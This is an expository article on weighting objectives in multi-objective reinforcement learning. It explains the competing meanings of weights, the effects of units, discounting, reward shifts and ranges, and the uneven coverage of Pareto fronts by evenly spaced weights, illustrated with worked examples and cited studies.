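# Objective scaling, normalization and the meaning of weights in multi-objective reinforcement learning

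## Weighted sums of rewards and what a weight is meant to say

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a machine to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. The learner, or agent, observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy, which is deterministic if it fixes one action for each situation and stochastic if it gives each possible action a probability. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards. Later rewards usually count for less, because each is multiplied by a discount factor between 0 and 1 once for every step of delay. Because chance affects what happens, the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats this goal as an instance of maximizing expected utility.

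Most practical tasks have more than one aim. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant, whose operators want energy, enough water for irrigation and a low risk of flooding. Multi-objective reinforcement learning treats each aim as an objective with its own reward signal and unit. At every step the agent receives a vector reward, a list with one number per objective. A policy's value vector lists its expected return for each objective.

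Unlike single numbers, value vectors often cannot be ranked. One way of running the reservoir may produce more energy than another but also more floods, and the two vectors alone don't determine which is better. Some policies can still be ruled out because another policy does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The value vectors of the remaining policies form the Pareto front. No available policy can improve on any of these vectors in one objective without doing worse in another.

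To choose a single policy from the front, a designer needs some further rule. The usual one is linear scalarization, or the weighted sum. The designer gives each objective a weight, multiplies each entry of the value vector by its weight, and adds:

score = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + wₙVₙ

By convention, the weights are non-negative and sum to one. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to decision-making under uncertain models, calls linear scalarizations "by far the most popular" choice for problems of this kind, and *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for multi-objective methods, attributes their popularity to simplicity. They are also technically convenient because the expectation of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the expectations. A designer can therefore apply the weights to the rewards at every step, pass the resulting single number to an ordinary learning algorithm,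 and still be maximizing the score above. Most non-linear rules don't allow this.

A weighted sum can select only the points of a front that lie on its outer, convex boundary, so no choice of weights gives the highest score to a policy in a concave part of the front.

Designers seldom derive their weights from anything. Hayes and colleagues describe the common routine, in which an engineer assigns rewards and penalties, trains the agent, and changes the numbers if its behaviour is unsatisfactory. They call this a "semi-blind manual process" and object that it leaves engineers guessing at trade-offs that someone else should decide, such as the government responsible for the reservoir. That decision-maker could instruct the engineers by stating weights, provided that both sides understood the weights to mean the same thing.

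### A delivery robot with three policies

A small example shows how weights select policies. Suppose a delivery robot has three deterministic policies, and its designer evaluates them on two objectives, the expected number of deliveries per shift and a safety score in points, where higher is safer. Under policy A, the robot hurries, and the value vector is (10, 0). Under policy B, it takes care at crossings, and the vector is (6, 5). Under policy C, it stays parked, and the vector is (0, 8). All three policies are on the Pareto front because none does at least as well as another on both objectives.

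Let w be the weight on deliveries, so that safety has weight 1 − w. The weighted sums are then simple functions of w.

| Policy | Deliveries | Safety score | Weighted sum | Scores highest when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10w | w is above 5/9 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 5 + w | w is between 1/3 and 5/9 |
| C | 0 | 8 | 8 − 8w | w is below 1/3 |

The boundaries come from setting pairs of scores equal. B and C tie when 5 + w = 8 − 8w, which gives w = 1/3. A and B tie when 10w = 5 + w, which gives w = 5/9. The best policy changes as w passes each of these values, which are called breakpoint weights. A and C also tie, at w = 4/9, but B scores one point more than either of them there, so that tie doesn't affect the choice.

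Changing the weight between two breakpoints does not change the chosen policy. The designer gets policy B at every w from 0.35 to 0.55, but raising w to 0.56 replaces B with A and loses all five safety points.

### What "safety gets weight 0.5" can mean

Suppose a designer gives safety a weight of 0.5. The formula determines how the computer uses that number, but the designer could have meant at least three things by it: an exchange rate between safety and the other objectives, the worth of a full swing from the worst safety outcome to the best, or safety's share of influence on training. People were confused about this before the problem appeared in machine learning. *Interpretation of criteria weights in multicriteria decision making* (1999) reports that weights mean different things under different rules for combining criteria, and that many decision makers and researchers have misunderstood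 or neglected the differences.

**An exchange rate between units.** Taken literally, the weighted sum trades one objective for another at a rate equal to the ratio of their weights. With 0.5 on each, one safety point is worth one delivery. This matches the formal definition in Hayes and colleagues, where each weight is the amount that one unit of an objective's value contributes to the total. Keeney's *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (2002) similarly defines a value trade-off as the gain on one objective needed to compensate for a loss on another. Hayes and colleagues point out that if the objectives are quantities of goods to buy and sell, the weights are their prices.

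Most training problems have no such prices. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a vacuuming robot whose objectives are floor area cleaned in square feet, power consumption in kilowatt-hours and effort at the joints in newton-metres. Few people have a considered view of how many square feet a newton-metre is worth, but a designer who gives each objective a weight of one third has set that rate at one square foot per newton-metre.

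**Swing weights.** In decision analysis, which helps people choose among options judged on several criteria, a weight normally refers to a stated range. To set a swing weight, the analyst asks how much it would matter to move one criterion from its worst level to its best, compared with doing the same for another. UK government analysts recommend this method in *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* because a unit on one scale need not equal a unit on another.

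Across the three policies, the robot's deliveries range from 0 to 10 and its safety score from 0 to 8. Equal swing weights therefore mean that eight safety points are worth ten deliveries, or 1.25 deliveries per point. When the same weights of 0.5 are read as exchange rates, each safety point is worth one delivery.

A designer may intend a weight to set an objective's share of influence on training. A learning algorithm changes the policy in small steps. It estimates each sampled action's advantage, which is how much better the action did than the average, and makes actions with a high advantage more likely. The designer may want half of this pressure to come from safety. Abdolmaleki and colleagues built a method around that idea. Instead of weights, the designer sets a limit for each objective on how far it may move the policy's action probabilities from their current values in one step.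 A larger limit gives an objective more influence, and a limit of zero gives it none. The limits do not depend on the units of the rewards. They also do not correspond directly to any particular weighted sum, so setting them does not specify a rate at which deliveries may be traded for safety.

In an ordinary weighted sum, a reward's influence depends on how much it varies among the behaviours the agent tries. Suppose the number of deliveries has a standard deviation of 4 across sampled shifts, the safety score has a standard deviation of 1, and the two vary independently. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the deliveries term has a variance of 4 and the safety term a variance of 0.25, so safety accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation that the algorithm learns from. To raise this to half, the designer would have to give safety four times the weight of deliveries, or 0.8 against 0.2.

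Each reading implies a weight w for deliveries in their original units, and that weight determines which policy the designer would get. The influence row assumes that the standard deviations stay at their starting values.

| What the stated weight means | w if safety gets 0.5 | Best policy | w if safety gets 0.4 | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rate between units | 0.50 | B | 0.60 | A |
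| Worth of a full swing | 0.44 | B | 0.55 | B |
| Share of influence | 0.20 | C | 0.23 | C |

At 0.5 the exchange-rate and swing readings both select policy B, but only because B is optimal over a wide range of weights. At 0.4 each of the three readings selects a different policy, so the same instruction can produce a robot that hurries, one that takes care or one that never leaves the depot. The swing reading still selects B, but only narrowly, with a score of 0.61 to A's 0.60 when both objectives are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The example is contrived and its numbers are small, but the disagreement does not depend on a fault in the learning algorithm, since each policy is correct under one reading of the instruction.

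### Why influence is the hardest of the three to pin down

An exchange rate is fixed once someone has chosen it, and a swing weight is fixed as long as the range is. Influence changes as the agent learns, and there are several defensible ways to measure it. Most of the recent work on it concerns language models, which developers now train on several rewards at once, such as correctness, format and length. A common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each prompt and scores every answer against the others in its group. If the developer adds the rewards before comparing the totals, the reward with the larger variance has more influence, as in the robot's case. *MO-GRPO* (2025) identifies this as a defect of GRPO and corrects it by computing a separate advantage for each reward.

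Equal variance within a group still does not guarantee equal influence. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (Zheng, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) measures a reward's contribution by its advantage energy, the sum of its squared advantages over a training batch. A reward contributes only in groups where the sampled answers differ on it. For a pass-or-fail reward that each answer earns with probability p, this happens in a group of G answers with probability 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ. Suppose answers come in groups of eight, earn a correctness reward half the time and pass a safety check 98 per cent of the time. They would then differ on correctness in 99 per cent of groups and on safety in 15 per cent. After the per-reward normalization that the paper analyses, energy is proportional to these frequencies, so with equal weights the safety check would provide roughly 13 per cent of the total, and less as the model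 got safer.

When two rewards are positively correlated, the variation they share enters the sum twice, as Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) show in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*. If each reward has been scaled to unit variance, the covariance of the sum with a given reward is that reward's own weight plus every other weight multiplied by the correlation between its reward and the given one. With weights of 0.7 on accuracy and 0.3 on length and a correlation of 0.5, the covariances are 0.85 for accuracy and 0.65 for length, which are much closer together than the weights.

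Olaleye and colleagues grant that whether this is an error depends on what the weights are supposed to weight. A developer who wants the weighted total of the raw rewards does not need to correct for correlation, but a correction is needed if a weight of 0.3 on length should cover only the part of length that does not move with accuracy. They adopt the latter view and mention another, under which a reward's covariance with the sum should equal its weight. So people can agree that a weight should express a reward's influence and still define influence differently.

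### Importance

Many people would instead say that a weight expresses how important its objective is. But *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives* (Parnell and Trainor, 2009) states that "there is no mathematical definition of importance weights." Asking how much someone prefers safety to speed leaves out how much of each is at stake. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) gives the example of buying a family car. Safety is important, but if every car on the list has about the same safety rating, safety cannot help the buyer choose among them and should get a low weight. According to the guide, inexperienced practitioners commonly make the mistake of giving safety a very high weight because it sounds important, even when its worst and best levels barely differ.

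The car example holds for swing weights but not for weights read as exchange rates. The amount a buyer would pay for one more point of safety need not change because the cars on offer are alike in safety. A low swing weight and a high price per point can therefore describe the same preference, and a designer who uses one in a formula meant for the other will get the trade-off wrong, possibly by a large factor.

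The exchange-rate reading should arguably be the default in reinforcement learning, because a weighted sum of raw rewards uses the weights as exchange rates. However, people may not have an exchange rate in mind. They may find swing weights easier to judge, but these require a range for each objective, and a designer often does not know before training how well or badly an agent can do on each one. Reading weights as influence requires neither exchange rates nor ranges, but it leaves the final trade-off unspecified.

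Mathematics can partly answer how much this matters outside a three-policy example, by establishing what a weighted sum must do when units, ranges or weights change. Training experiments can test whether control systems and language models respond to weights as the mathematics predicts. Studies that ask people to state weights provide evidence on whether the numbers they give mean what weights mean in the formula.

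## Why weights depend on units and ranges

The robot's designer can count deliveries in a different unit without changing anything about the robot. Suppose the training code now awards 100 points for each delivery, while the safety score stays the same. The value vectors become (1000, 0) for policy A, which hurries, (600, 5) for policy B, which takes care at crossings, and (0, 8) for policy C, which stays parked. Equal weights of 0.5 and 0.5 selected policy B in the old units, but they now select policy A, because A scores 500, B 302.5 and C 4.

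Policy B can still score highest, but only when w, the weight on deliveries, is between 1/201 and 1/81 (about 0.0050 and 0.0123). Before the change, the interval was 1/3 to 5/9.

### The rescaling rule

If a designer multiplies objective k by a positive number cₖ, its term in the weighted sum grows by the same factor. Dividing the weight by cₖ cancels this. The weights then no longer sum to one, so the designer divides each of them by their total:

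new wₖ = (wₖ/cₖ) / (w₁/c₁ + w₂/c₂ + … + wₙ/cₙ)

The final division only multiplies the whole score by a constant. *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (2023) proves that multiplying the total reward by a positive constant multiplies the value of every action by that constant, so the best action stays the same. For the robot, c is 100 for deliveries and 1 for safety. The old weight of 0.5 on deliveries becomes 0.005/0.505, or about 0.0099, which falls inside B's new interval.

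With only three policies, the designer could depart somewhat from the rule and still get B. But only weights that follow the rule preserve the exchange rates between objectives, so only they guarantee the same choice whatever policies are available.

"Equal weights" therefore has no meaning until someone has fixed the units. OpenMDAO's *Multiobjective optimization*, a documentation page for engineering design software, gives the example of adding an aircraft's structural weight in kilograms to its drag coefficient. If the structural weight is around 5,000 and the drag coefficient around 0.1, then with equal objective weights, eliminating drag would be worth as much as removing 100 grams of structure. If the structural weight were in tonnes, eliminating drag would be worth as much as removing 100 kilograms.

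Engineers often address this by scaling the objectives first. *Gradient Based Biobjective Shape Optimization to Improve Reliability and Cost* (2019), which concerns ceramic components, has two objectives of very different magnitude and multiplies them by scaling factors c₁ and c₂ so that the solutions will be consistent with the preferences the weight expresses. This is sensible, but it moves part of the preference into the scaling factors. The optimizer uses only the products of weights and factors, so doubling c₁ has the same effect as doubling the weight on the first objective. Readers therefore need both the weight and the factors to know the trade-off.

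### What sets the scale of a return

In reinforcement learning, the weights apply to expected returns, and a return is a sum of rewards over time. Its size therefore depends on the reward's unit, how often the reward arrives, how long each episode lasts, and how much the discount factor shrinks later rewards.

Hayes and colleagues give the example of a reservoir whose designer rewards the agent for power at every time step and gives it a large penalty when a flood occurs. Suppose the power reward is one point per step, the flood penalty is 1,000 points, and there is no discounting. If the agent acts once a day, the flood penalty cancels the reward for 1,000 days of power, or about two years and nine months. If the designer then lets the agent act every hour and forgets to divide the power reward by 24, the penalty cancels only about six weeks of power, even though the weights and the names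 of the objectives are the same.

The discount factor γ also changes the size of a steady penalty relative to a final bonus. A reward of r at each of T steps has a return of r(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ). Over a long episode this approaches r/(1 − γ), which is 10r when γ is 0.9 and 1,000r when γ is 0.999. A single bonus of b that arrives after T steps has a return of γᵀb. The following table shows an episode of 100 steps with an energy penalty of 0.1 points at each step and a 10-point bonus after the last step for finishing the task.

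| Discount factor | Total energy penalty | Finishing bonus | Penalty divided by bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.999 | 9.5 | 9.0 | 1.1 |
| 0.99 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.95 | 2.0 | 0.06 | 34 |

If a designer calibrates equal weights without discounting and then trains with a discount factor of 0.95, the value of finishing relative to energy falls by a factor of 34. People usually choose the discount factor for other reasons, such as stabilizing learning, and may not think of it as part of the trade-off.

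Changing the discount factor γ can also change which policy is best. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that this happens for some reward functions, and part of its proof involves the equation 0.1/(1 − γ) = γ. The left side is the return from receiving 0.1 points at every step forever, and the right side is the return from receiving a single point one step from now. The two are equal when γ is about 0.11 or 0.89. The single point is worth more between those values and less outside them. If the stream and the single point belonged to different objectives with equal weights, the preferred objective would change twice as γ rose from 0 to 1.

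Abdolmaleki and colleagues conclude that knowing which objectives matter more does not by itself narrow down the reasonable weights, because the designer must also know the scale of each reward. Even systems that infer weights from people's choices have to deal with scale. *MORAL* (2022) describes one that keeps a probability distribution over possible weights and updates it after each choice. When the rewards are large, a single choice can rule out a large part of that distribution. The system therefore divides each reward function by the size of the return that a policy trained on it earns. The return is a better measure of scale than a single reward because it already reflects the episode length and the discount factor.

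### Adding a constant

Scaling an objective alters the trade-off unless its weight changes too, but shifting the zero point of its return doesn't affect how policies rank. If every policy's safety return rises by 50 points, every weighted sum rises by 50 times the safety weight, so the ranking stays the same.

This is not true of the reward at each step. Adding a constant b to every reward adds b(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) to the return of an episode of T steps, or bT without discounting, so the constant is added more times under policies with longer episodes. Suppose the robot's shift ends when its battery runs out, after 4 hours under policy A, 8 under B and 12 under C. The table gives the scores with the original units and equal weights, first unchanged and then with one safety point added or subtracted for every hour of the shift.

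| Policy | Hours | Original score | One point added per hour | One point subtracted per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| B | 8 | 5.5 | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 12 | 4.0 | 10.0 | −2.0 |

The extra point puts the parked robot first because it is on duty longest. With the deduction, the hurrying robot ranks first because it finishes soonest. If every shift had lasted eight hours, policy B would have ranked first in all three cases.

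*Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* extends its proof from scaling to shifting and concludes that adding a constant to every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. That is correct for tasks that never end, but the general statement lacks a condition. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) states that all possible trajectories from each state must have the same length. Continuing tasks and tasks with a fixed number of steps meet this condition, while tasks that stop when the agent reaches a goal typically do not.

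The same paper shows that a constant can enter a learned reward without anyone choosing it. Developers often learn a reward function from people's judgements of which of two short clips of behaviour is better, assuming that people favour the clip with the larger sum of rewards. If the clips are equally long, adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't affect the comparison, so the judgements can't determine the constant. The learned reward then has an arbitrary offset, which can change which policy is optimal in a task of variable length.

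Potential-based shaping is a safe way to add rewards at every step. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each step's reward. Discounting and summing these additions over T steps cancels the intermediate potentials and leaves γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(first state). *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, in tasks that end, setting the potential of every final state to zero makes this remainder the same for every policy. A designer can therefore shape one objective to speed up learning without changing its trade-off with the others, whereas an ordinary bonus for each step survived could change it.

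### Range

Once a designer has fixed the units and the time scale, the rescaling rule completely removes the weights' dependence on units. The weights still depend on the objectives' ranges, because those ranges come from what the available policies can achieve.

Suppose an engineer fits the robot with better brakes, so that even hurrying is nearly safe. The three value vectors, in the original units, are now (10, 7.5), (6, 7.9) and (0, 8). A designer who cares a great deal about safety gives it a weight of 0.9. The scores are 7.75 for A, 7.71 for B and 7.20 for C, so the robot hurries, as it does at every safety weight below about 0.91.

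The calculation is correct. Weights of 0.9 for safety and 0.1 for deliveries make one safety point worth nine deliveries. The designer's high weight on safety still applies, but taking care at crossings now gains only 0.4 safety points. That gain is worth 3.6 deliveries, less than the four deliveries lost by taking care.

In general, objective k can change the difference between two policies' scores by at most wₖRₖ, where Rₖ is the objective's range over the available policies. If the other objectives already put one policy ahead of every other by more than this amount, objective k cannot affect the choice. In the example, safety has the larger weight but contributes at most 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 to the difference, while deliveries contribute up to 0.1 × 10 = 1. When a change of unit multiplies an objective's range by some factor, the rescaling rule divides its weight by the same factor, so the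 relative sizes of these products do not depend on the units.

Swing weights also measure these products. The new brakes should therefore lower safety's swing weight but not its exchange rate, as with the cars of similar safety. Experiments suggest, however, that people often adjust the weight too little.

Warnings about units sometimes don't distinguish the size of an objective's values from their range. *Multi-objective combinatorial optimization problems*, documentation for spsann, a package that plans where to take spatial samples, cautions that the objective with the largest values may dominate numerically, so the weights may not express the user's true preferences. This is useful advice because large values often vary widely, but at equal weights, an objective that stays between 5,000 and 5,001 has less effect on the choice than one that runs from 0 to 10.

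Ignoring ranges can undermine carefully chosen weights. *Hierarchical Bayesian Approach for Improving Weights for Solving Multi-Objective Route Optimization Problem* (Beed, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) proposes deriving weights from a survey in which each person votes for the single most important objective. An objective's weight is its share of the vote, refined by a statistical model. The paper assumes "without any loss of generality" that the objectives are already normalized, meaning shifted and rescaled to comparable size. This assumption does not affect the mathematics of the survey model, but the trade-off between the objectives depends on how they were normalized. Suppose 40 per cent vote for travel time and 60 per cent for cost, and that normalization divides each objective by its range. If the routes differ by up to 30 minutes and £10, these weights value a minute at about 22 pence.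 Adding one very slow route could stretch the range of times to 60 minutes, and a minute would then be worth 11 pence, even though the votes had not changed. Different normalization schemes, such as those based on extremes or on standard deviations, make the meaning of a weight depend on different features of the problem.

### Which solution a set of weights yields

Even with units and ranges in hand, a designer cannot read the outcome from the weights. Consider two objectives and a smooth Pareto front that bulges outwards. A small move along the front gains a little of the first objective, dV₁, and loses a little of the second, dV₂, so the score changes by w₁dV₁ − w₂dV₂. At the best point no small move improves the score, which requires

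dV₂/dV₁ = w₁/w₂

The weighted sum therefore selects the point where the exchange rate between objectives along the front equals the rate set by the weights. If no point has that rate, the solution is at one end of the front. How much of each objective the solution achieves depends on the shape of the front, which is usually unknown before training. For this reason, Hayes and colleagues warn that an engineer cannot expect to double a plant's average power output by doubling the reward for power.

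In *Survey of multi-objective optimization methods for engineering*, Marler and Arora (2004) use the term preference function for the function in a decision-maker's mind that would rank all outcomes perfectly. A weighted sum with constant weights can match this function only if the decision-maker would trade one objective for another at the same rate everywhere. Otherwise, they note, citing Achille Messac, the weights would have to be functions of the objectives. Even weights that seem satisfactory in advance may therefore give an unacceptable solution, and the designer may have to solve the problem again with new ones. According to Beed and colleagues, Marler and Arora concluded in 2010 that the weighted sum gives only a linear estimate of the preference function and cannot represent more complex preferences.

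In the original robot example, a designer's honest answers can still lead to the wrong policy. Suppose the designer values each of the first five safety points at 2.5 deliveries and each further point at 0.5. Measured in deliveries, policy A is then worth 10, policy B 18.5 and policy C 14, so the designer strongly prefers B. Asked for an exchange rate, the designer will say 2.5 when imagining a dangerous robot, which makes the weighted sum select C, or 0.5 when imagining a safe one, which makes it select A. Only a rate between 0.8 and 2 selects B. To give such a rate, the designer would need to know roughly where the solution will lie, but the weights are needed to find that solution.

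Because of these difficulties, Marler and Arora's 2004 survey recommends making objectives dimensionless when they have different units, particularly if the user must state preferences before seeing any solutions. Their *Function-transformation methods for multi-objective optimization* (2005) also favours similar units and orders of magnitude, and finds that unrestricted weights work well for producing a single solution that reflects preferences. Only the ratios of the weights affect the choice, so the weights need not sum to one. The robot's designer could fix the weight on deliveries at 1, and the weight on safety would then be the number of deliveries that one safety point is worth.

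### Stating weights as exchange rates

An economist might reply that weights are still meaningful, just as prices are even though they change with the currency. If each delivery is rescored as 100 points, "one safety point is worth one delivery" becomes "one safety point is worth 100 delivery points", which describes the same trade-off. That trade-off also stays the same when the robot gets new brakes or another policy becomes available.

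The reply is correct and fully answers the objection about units. It also shows why a list such as "safety 0.5, speed 0.5" is a poor record of what a designer decided. A usable record would include the unit of each reward, whether the reward arrives at every step or once per episode, the length of a step, the discount factor, and any scaling the software applies before or after the weights. Weights copied from another project keep their meaning only if all of these match.

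The harder requirement is that the designer must have a trade-off rate in mind, and it was already doubtful that the vacuuming robot's designer had one. The delivery robot's safety score is an invented scale, so a rate of one delivery per point means little until someone specifies what a point corresponds to, such as a given reduction in the chance of a collision. Engineers have used the weighted sum for decades, but *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) still lists interpreting the weights in practice among the method's difficulties.

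Choosing meaningful weights is even harder when the rewards are learned. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) considers an agent that has only estimates of the true objectives, learned from people's preferences. Weights on the estimates then act as a different set of coefficients on the true objectives. These coefficients are guaranteed to be proper weights, non-negative and summing to one, only if the weights on the estimates satisfy an extra condition. For problems with three objectives, the paper also bounds how far the resulting policy can fall short of the true Pareto front, but the bound is proportional to the largest range of any objective. A designer can therefore state an exact exchange rate between two learned scores without knowing the rate between the true objectives.

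## Why evenly spaced weights cover a front unevenly

A designer who doesn't know in advance which weights will give a good result can try several. The usual procedure is to train one policy for each weight on an even grid, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, and let the decision-maker choose among the results. This works only if the policies lie at reasonable intervals along the Pareto front. Often, several weights give almost the same policy, while a long stretch of the front has no trained policy.

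### The geometry

Let f₁ and f₂ be a policy's expected returns on two objectives, and suppose the front is a smooth curve f₂ = g(f₁) that bulges outwards, so that each further unit of f₁ costs more of f₂ than the last. As before, the weighted sum selects the point where the exchange rate along the front equals the rate set by the weights. If w is the weight on f₁, a straight line with slope −w/(1 − w) just touches the front at that point:

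g′(f₁) = −w/(1 − w)

Changing the weight tilts the line, and the point of contact rolls along the curve. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, gave a geometrical argument for why weighted sums reach all parts of a front only when it bulges outwards throughout. The slope condition also determines the spacing. Differentiating both sides with respect to w gives

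df₁/dw = −1/((1 − w)² g″(f₁))

The second derivative g″ is negative on such a front, so f₁ rises with its weight, slowly where the front curves strongly and quickly where it is nearly straight. A slight tilt of the line moves the point of contact from one end of a nearly straight stretch to the other, but on a sharp bend even a large tilt barely moves it. Evenly spaced weights therefore produce solutions that cluster on the bends and leave gaps along the straighter stretches.

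The factor (1 − w)² appears because the formula measures movement in f₁ alone. For the distance s along the front, the result is

ds/dw = 1/(κ(w² + (1 − w)²))

where κ is the curvature, or one divided by the radius of the circle that fits the curve best at that point. The expression w² + (1 − w)² is always between 0.5 and 1, so it can at most double the speed. Any larger variation comes from the curvature.

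*SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) calls ds/dw the traversal speed and derives it for reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from a reference policy. In the simplest case, a bandit problem where the agent chooses a single action, the speed is √(w² + (1 − w)²)/β times the variance of r₁ − r₂ across the policy's choices, where β is the strength of the penalty and r₁ and r₂ are an action's two rewards. Suppose there are two actions, one better on each objective. The variance is about 25 times larger when the policy chooses each action half the time than when it chooses one of them 99 per cent of the time. A given change of weight therefore moves the policy much further along the front when it chooses both actions often than when it nearly always chooses the same one.

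### A worked front

The front f₂ = 1 − f₁², with f₁ between 0 and 1, has slope −2f₁. The weighted sum wf₁ + (1 − w)f₂ therefore selects f₁ = w/(2(1 − w)) until f₁ reaches its limit of 1 at w = 2/3. The last column of the table gives the selected f₁, in its original units, when the training code multiplies f₁ by 10 before weighting.

| Weight on f₁ | f₁ | f₂ | f₁ after scaling by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
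| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.056 | 0.997 | 0.556 |
| 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.984 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.214 | 0.954 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.333 | 0.889 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.438 | 1 |
| 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the original units, eleven training runs produce eight different policies. The first two policies are 0.056 apart and the last two are 0.50 apart, about nine times as far. The curvature at the left end of the front is about eleven times that at the right end, and weights between 0.55 and 0.67 cover half of the front's length.

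The last four runs are identical because the front's slope is never steeper than −2, and a weight above 2/3 corresponds to a steeper slope.

After the scaling, the solution is f₁ = 5w/(1 − w), which reaches 1 at w = 1/6. Nine of the eleven weights now select the endpoint. The rescaling rule can recover the six interior policies, but at weights between 0.011 and 0.130, where the even grid has only one point.

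Evenly spaced weights would give evenly spaced points if the optimal point moved along the front at a constant speed as w changed. This requires the curvature to be proportional to 1/(w² + (1 − w)²), so the front must be twice as curved where its slope is −1 as at an end where it is horizontal or vertical. A quarter circle has constant curvature and comes fairly close to even spacing. With weights in steps of 0.1, the longest gap between neighboring points is 1.8 times the shortest. But a designer usually does not know the front's shape before training, and a front that met the condition would generally stop meeting it if one objective were rescaled.

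Whether even weights give even points also depends on the rule for combining objectives. In *UMOEA/D*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) study a form of Tchebycheff scalarization that divides each objective's shortfall from an ideal point by its weight and minimizes the largest result. They find that under this rule, too, even weights give even points only in special cases, such as a test problem with a flat front. But a flat front is the worst case for a weighted sum. With two objectives, every weight but one selects an endpoint, and at the remaining weight all points on the front tie.

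### How uneven the coverage is in practice

Jiang and colleagues measured how well evenly spaced weights cover the front on three standard control problems and one language-model task. In Deep Sea Treasure, the agent trades the value of a treasure against travel time. In Fishwood, it divides its effort between fishing and collecting wood. In the mountain-car problem, an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley quickly and with little effort. The table gives the longest distance between neighbouring solutions divided by the shortest, so 1 means perfectly even spacing. It compares evenly spaced weights with two methods described below, SURF, which is the paper's method for adjusting the weights, and the older optimistic linear support.

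| Task | Even weights | Linear support | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | 17.2 | 26.9 | 1.5 |
| Fishwood | 1.8 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Mountain car | 75.0 | 9.5 | 3.8 |
| Summarization with a language model | 5.9 | not tested | 2.9 |

On Deep Sea Treasure, the grid also approximated the front less well than SURF did. With the same training budget, its hypervolume was less than half of SURF's. Hypervolume is the area of outcomes, bounded by a fixed reference point, that at least one solution improves on. On Fishwood, the two methods had nearly identical hypervolumes.

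The mountain-car figure of 75 is less informative than it looks because the ratio becomes very large whenever two solutions almost coincide. Its standard deviation over eight repetitions was 97. A steadier measure, the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean, fell from 0.73 with even weights to 0.44 with SURF.

The language-model task was to summarize Reddit posts, with one reward for quality and another for faithfulness to the facts. The ratio for SURF again varied a lot, with a mean of 2.9 and a standard deviation of 5.4, partly because each estimate used only 64 prompts. The steadier measure improved from 0.65 to 0.30.

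The same problem arises with more objectives, but adjusting the weights has so far helped less. *SURFACE* (Jiang, Sattigeri and Chen, 2026) extends SURF to three or more objectives by dividing the front into patches that correspond to cells of the weight grid. The paper reports the largest relative deviation of any patch from equal area, where 0 is ideal. Adjusting the weights reduced this deviation from 1.07 to 0.25 on Deep Sea Treasure, but only from 0.45 to 0.39 on a three-objective task and from 1.02 to 0.94 on a six-objective one.

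*LEMUR* (2026) describes a method that starts from equally spaced weights and adapts them during training. On a simulated running task, keeping the initial weights fixed led to comparable returns, which suggests that adapting them is not always worth the effort. The comparison concerns returns, not spacing, so it doesn't show that the fixed weights covered the front evenly.

### Searching from evenly spaced positions

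One remedy is to specify positions in the space of objectives instead of weights, as in normal-boundary intersection, which Das and Dennis proposed in 1998. With two objectives, the designer first optimizes each one separately to find the ends of the front, then draws a straight line between them and marks evenly spaced points on it. From each mark, an optimizer moves outwards as far as it can, at right angles to the line when both objectives have the same range. The point where it stops becomes a solution.

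On the example front, eleven marks give eleven different policies, and the longest gap is only 1.2 times the shortest. Das and Dennis prove that the method does not depend on the relative scales of the objectives, so multiplying f₁ by 10 would give the same eleven policies. The method can also reach parts of a front that no weighted sum can.

Each search, however, must find a policy whose value vector lies exactly on a given line. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm maximizes a single reward and cannot directly impose this constraint. The method can also return points that are not on the Pareto front. De Weck and Willcox, in lecture slides for an MIT course on design optimization, praise its "remarkably even distribution" of points but warn that some fronts need a further step to filter out inferior solutions.

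### Adding weights where there are gaps

The same slides present the adaptive weighted-sum method of Kim and de Weck, which starts with a coarse grid of weights and refines it. After the first runs, the designer measures the distances between neighbouring solutions, removes near-duplicates, and assigns more runs to the longer gaps. A weight halfway between two old ones may not split a gap evenly. On the worked front, the solutions for weights 0.6 and 0.7 are 0.50 apart, and a run at weight 0.65 divides that gap into gaps of 0.35 and 0.16. Kim and de Weck therefore add constraints that keep new solutions inside the gap. The method requires constrained searches and several rounds of optimization, and the total number of runs is hard to predict.

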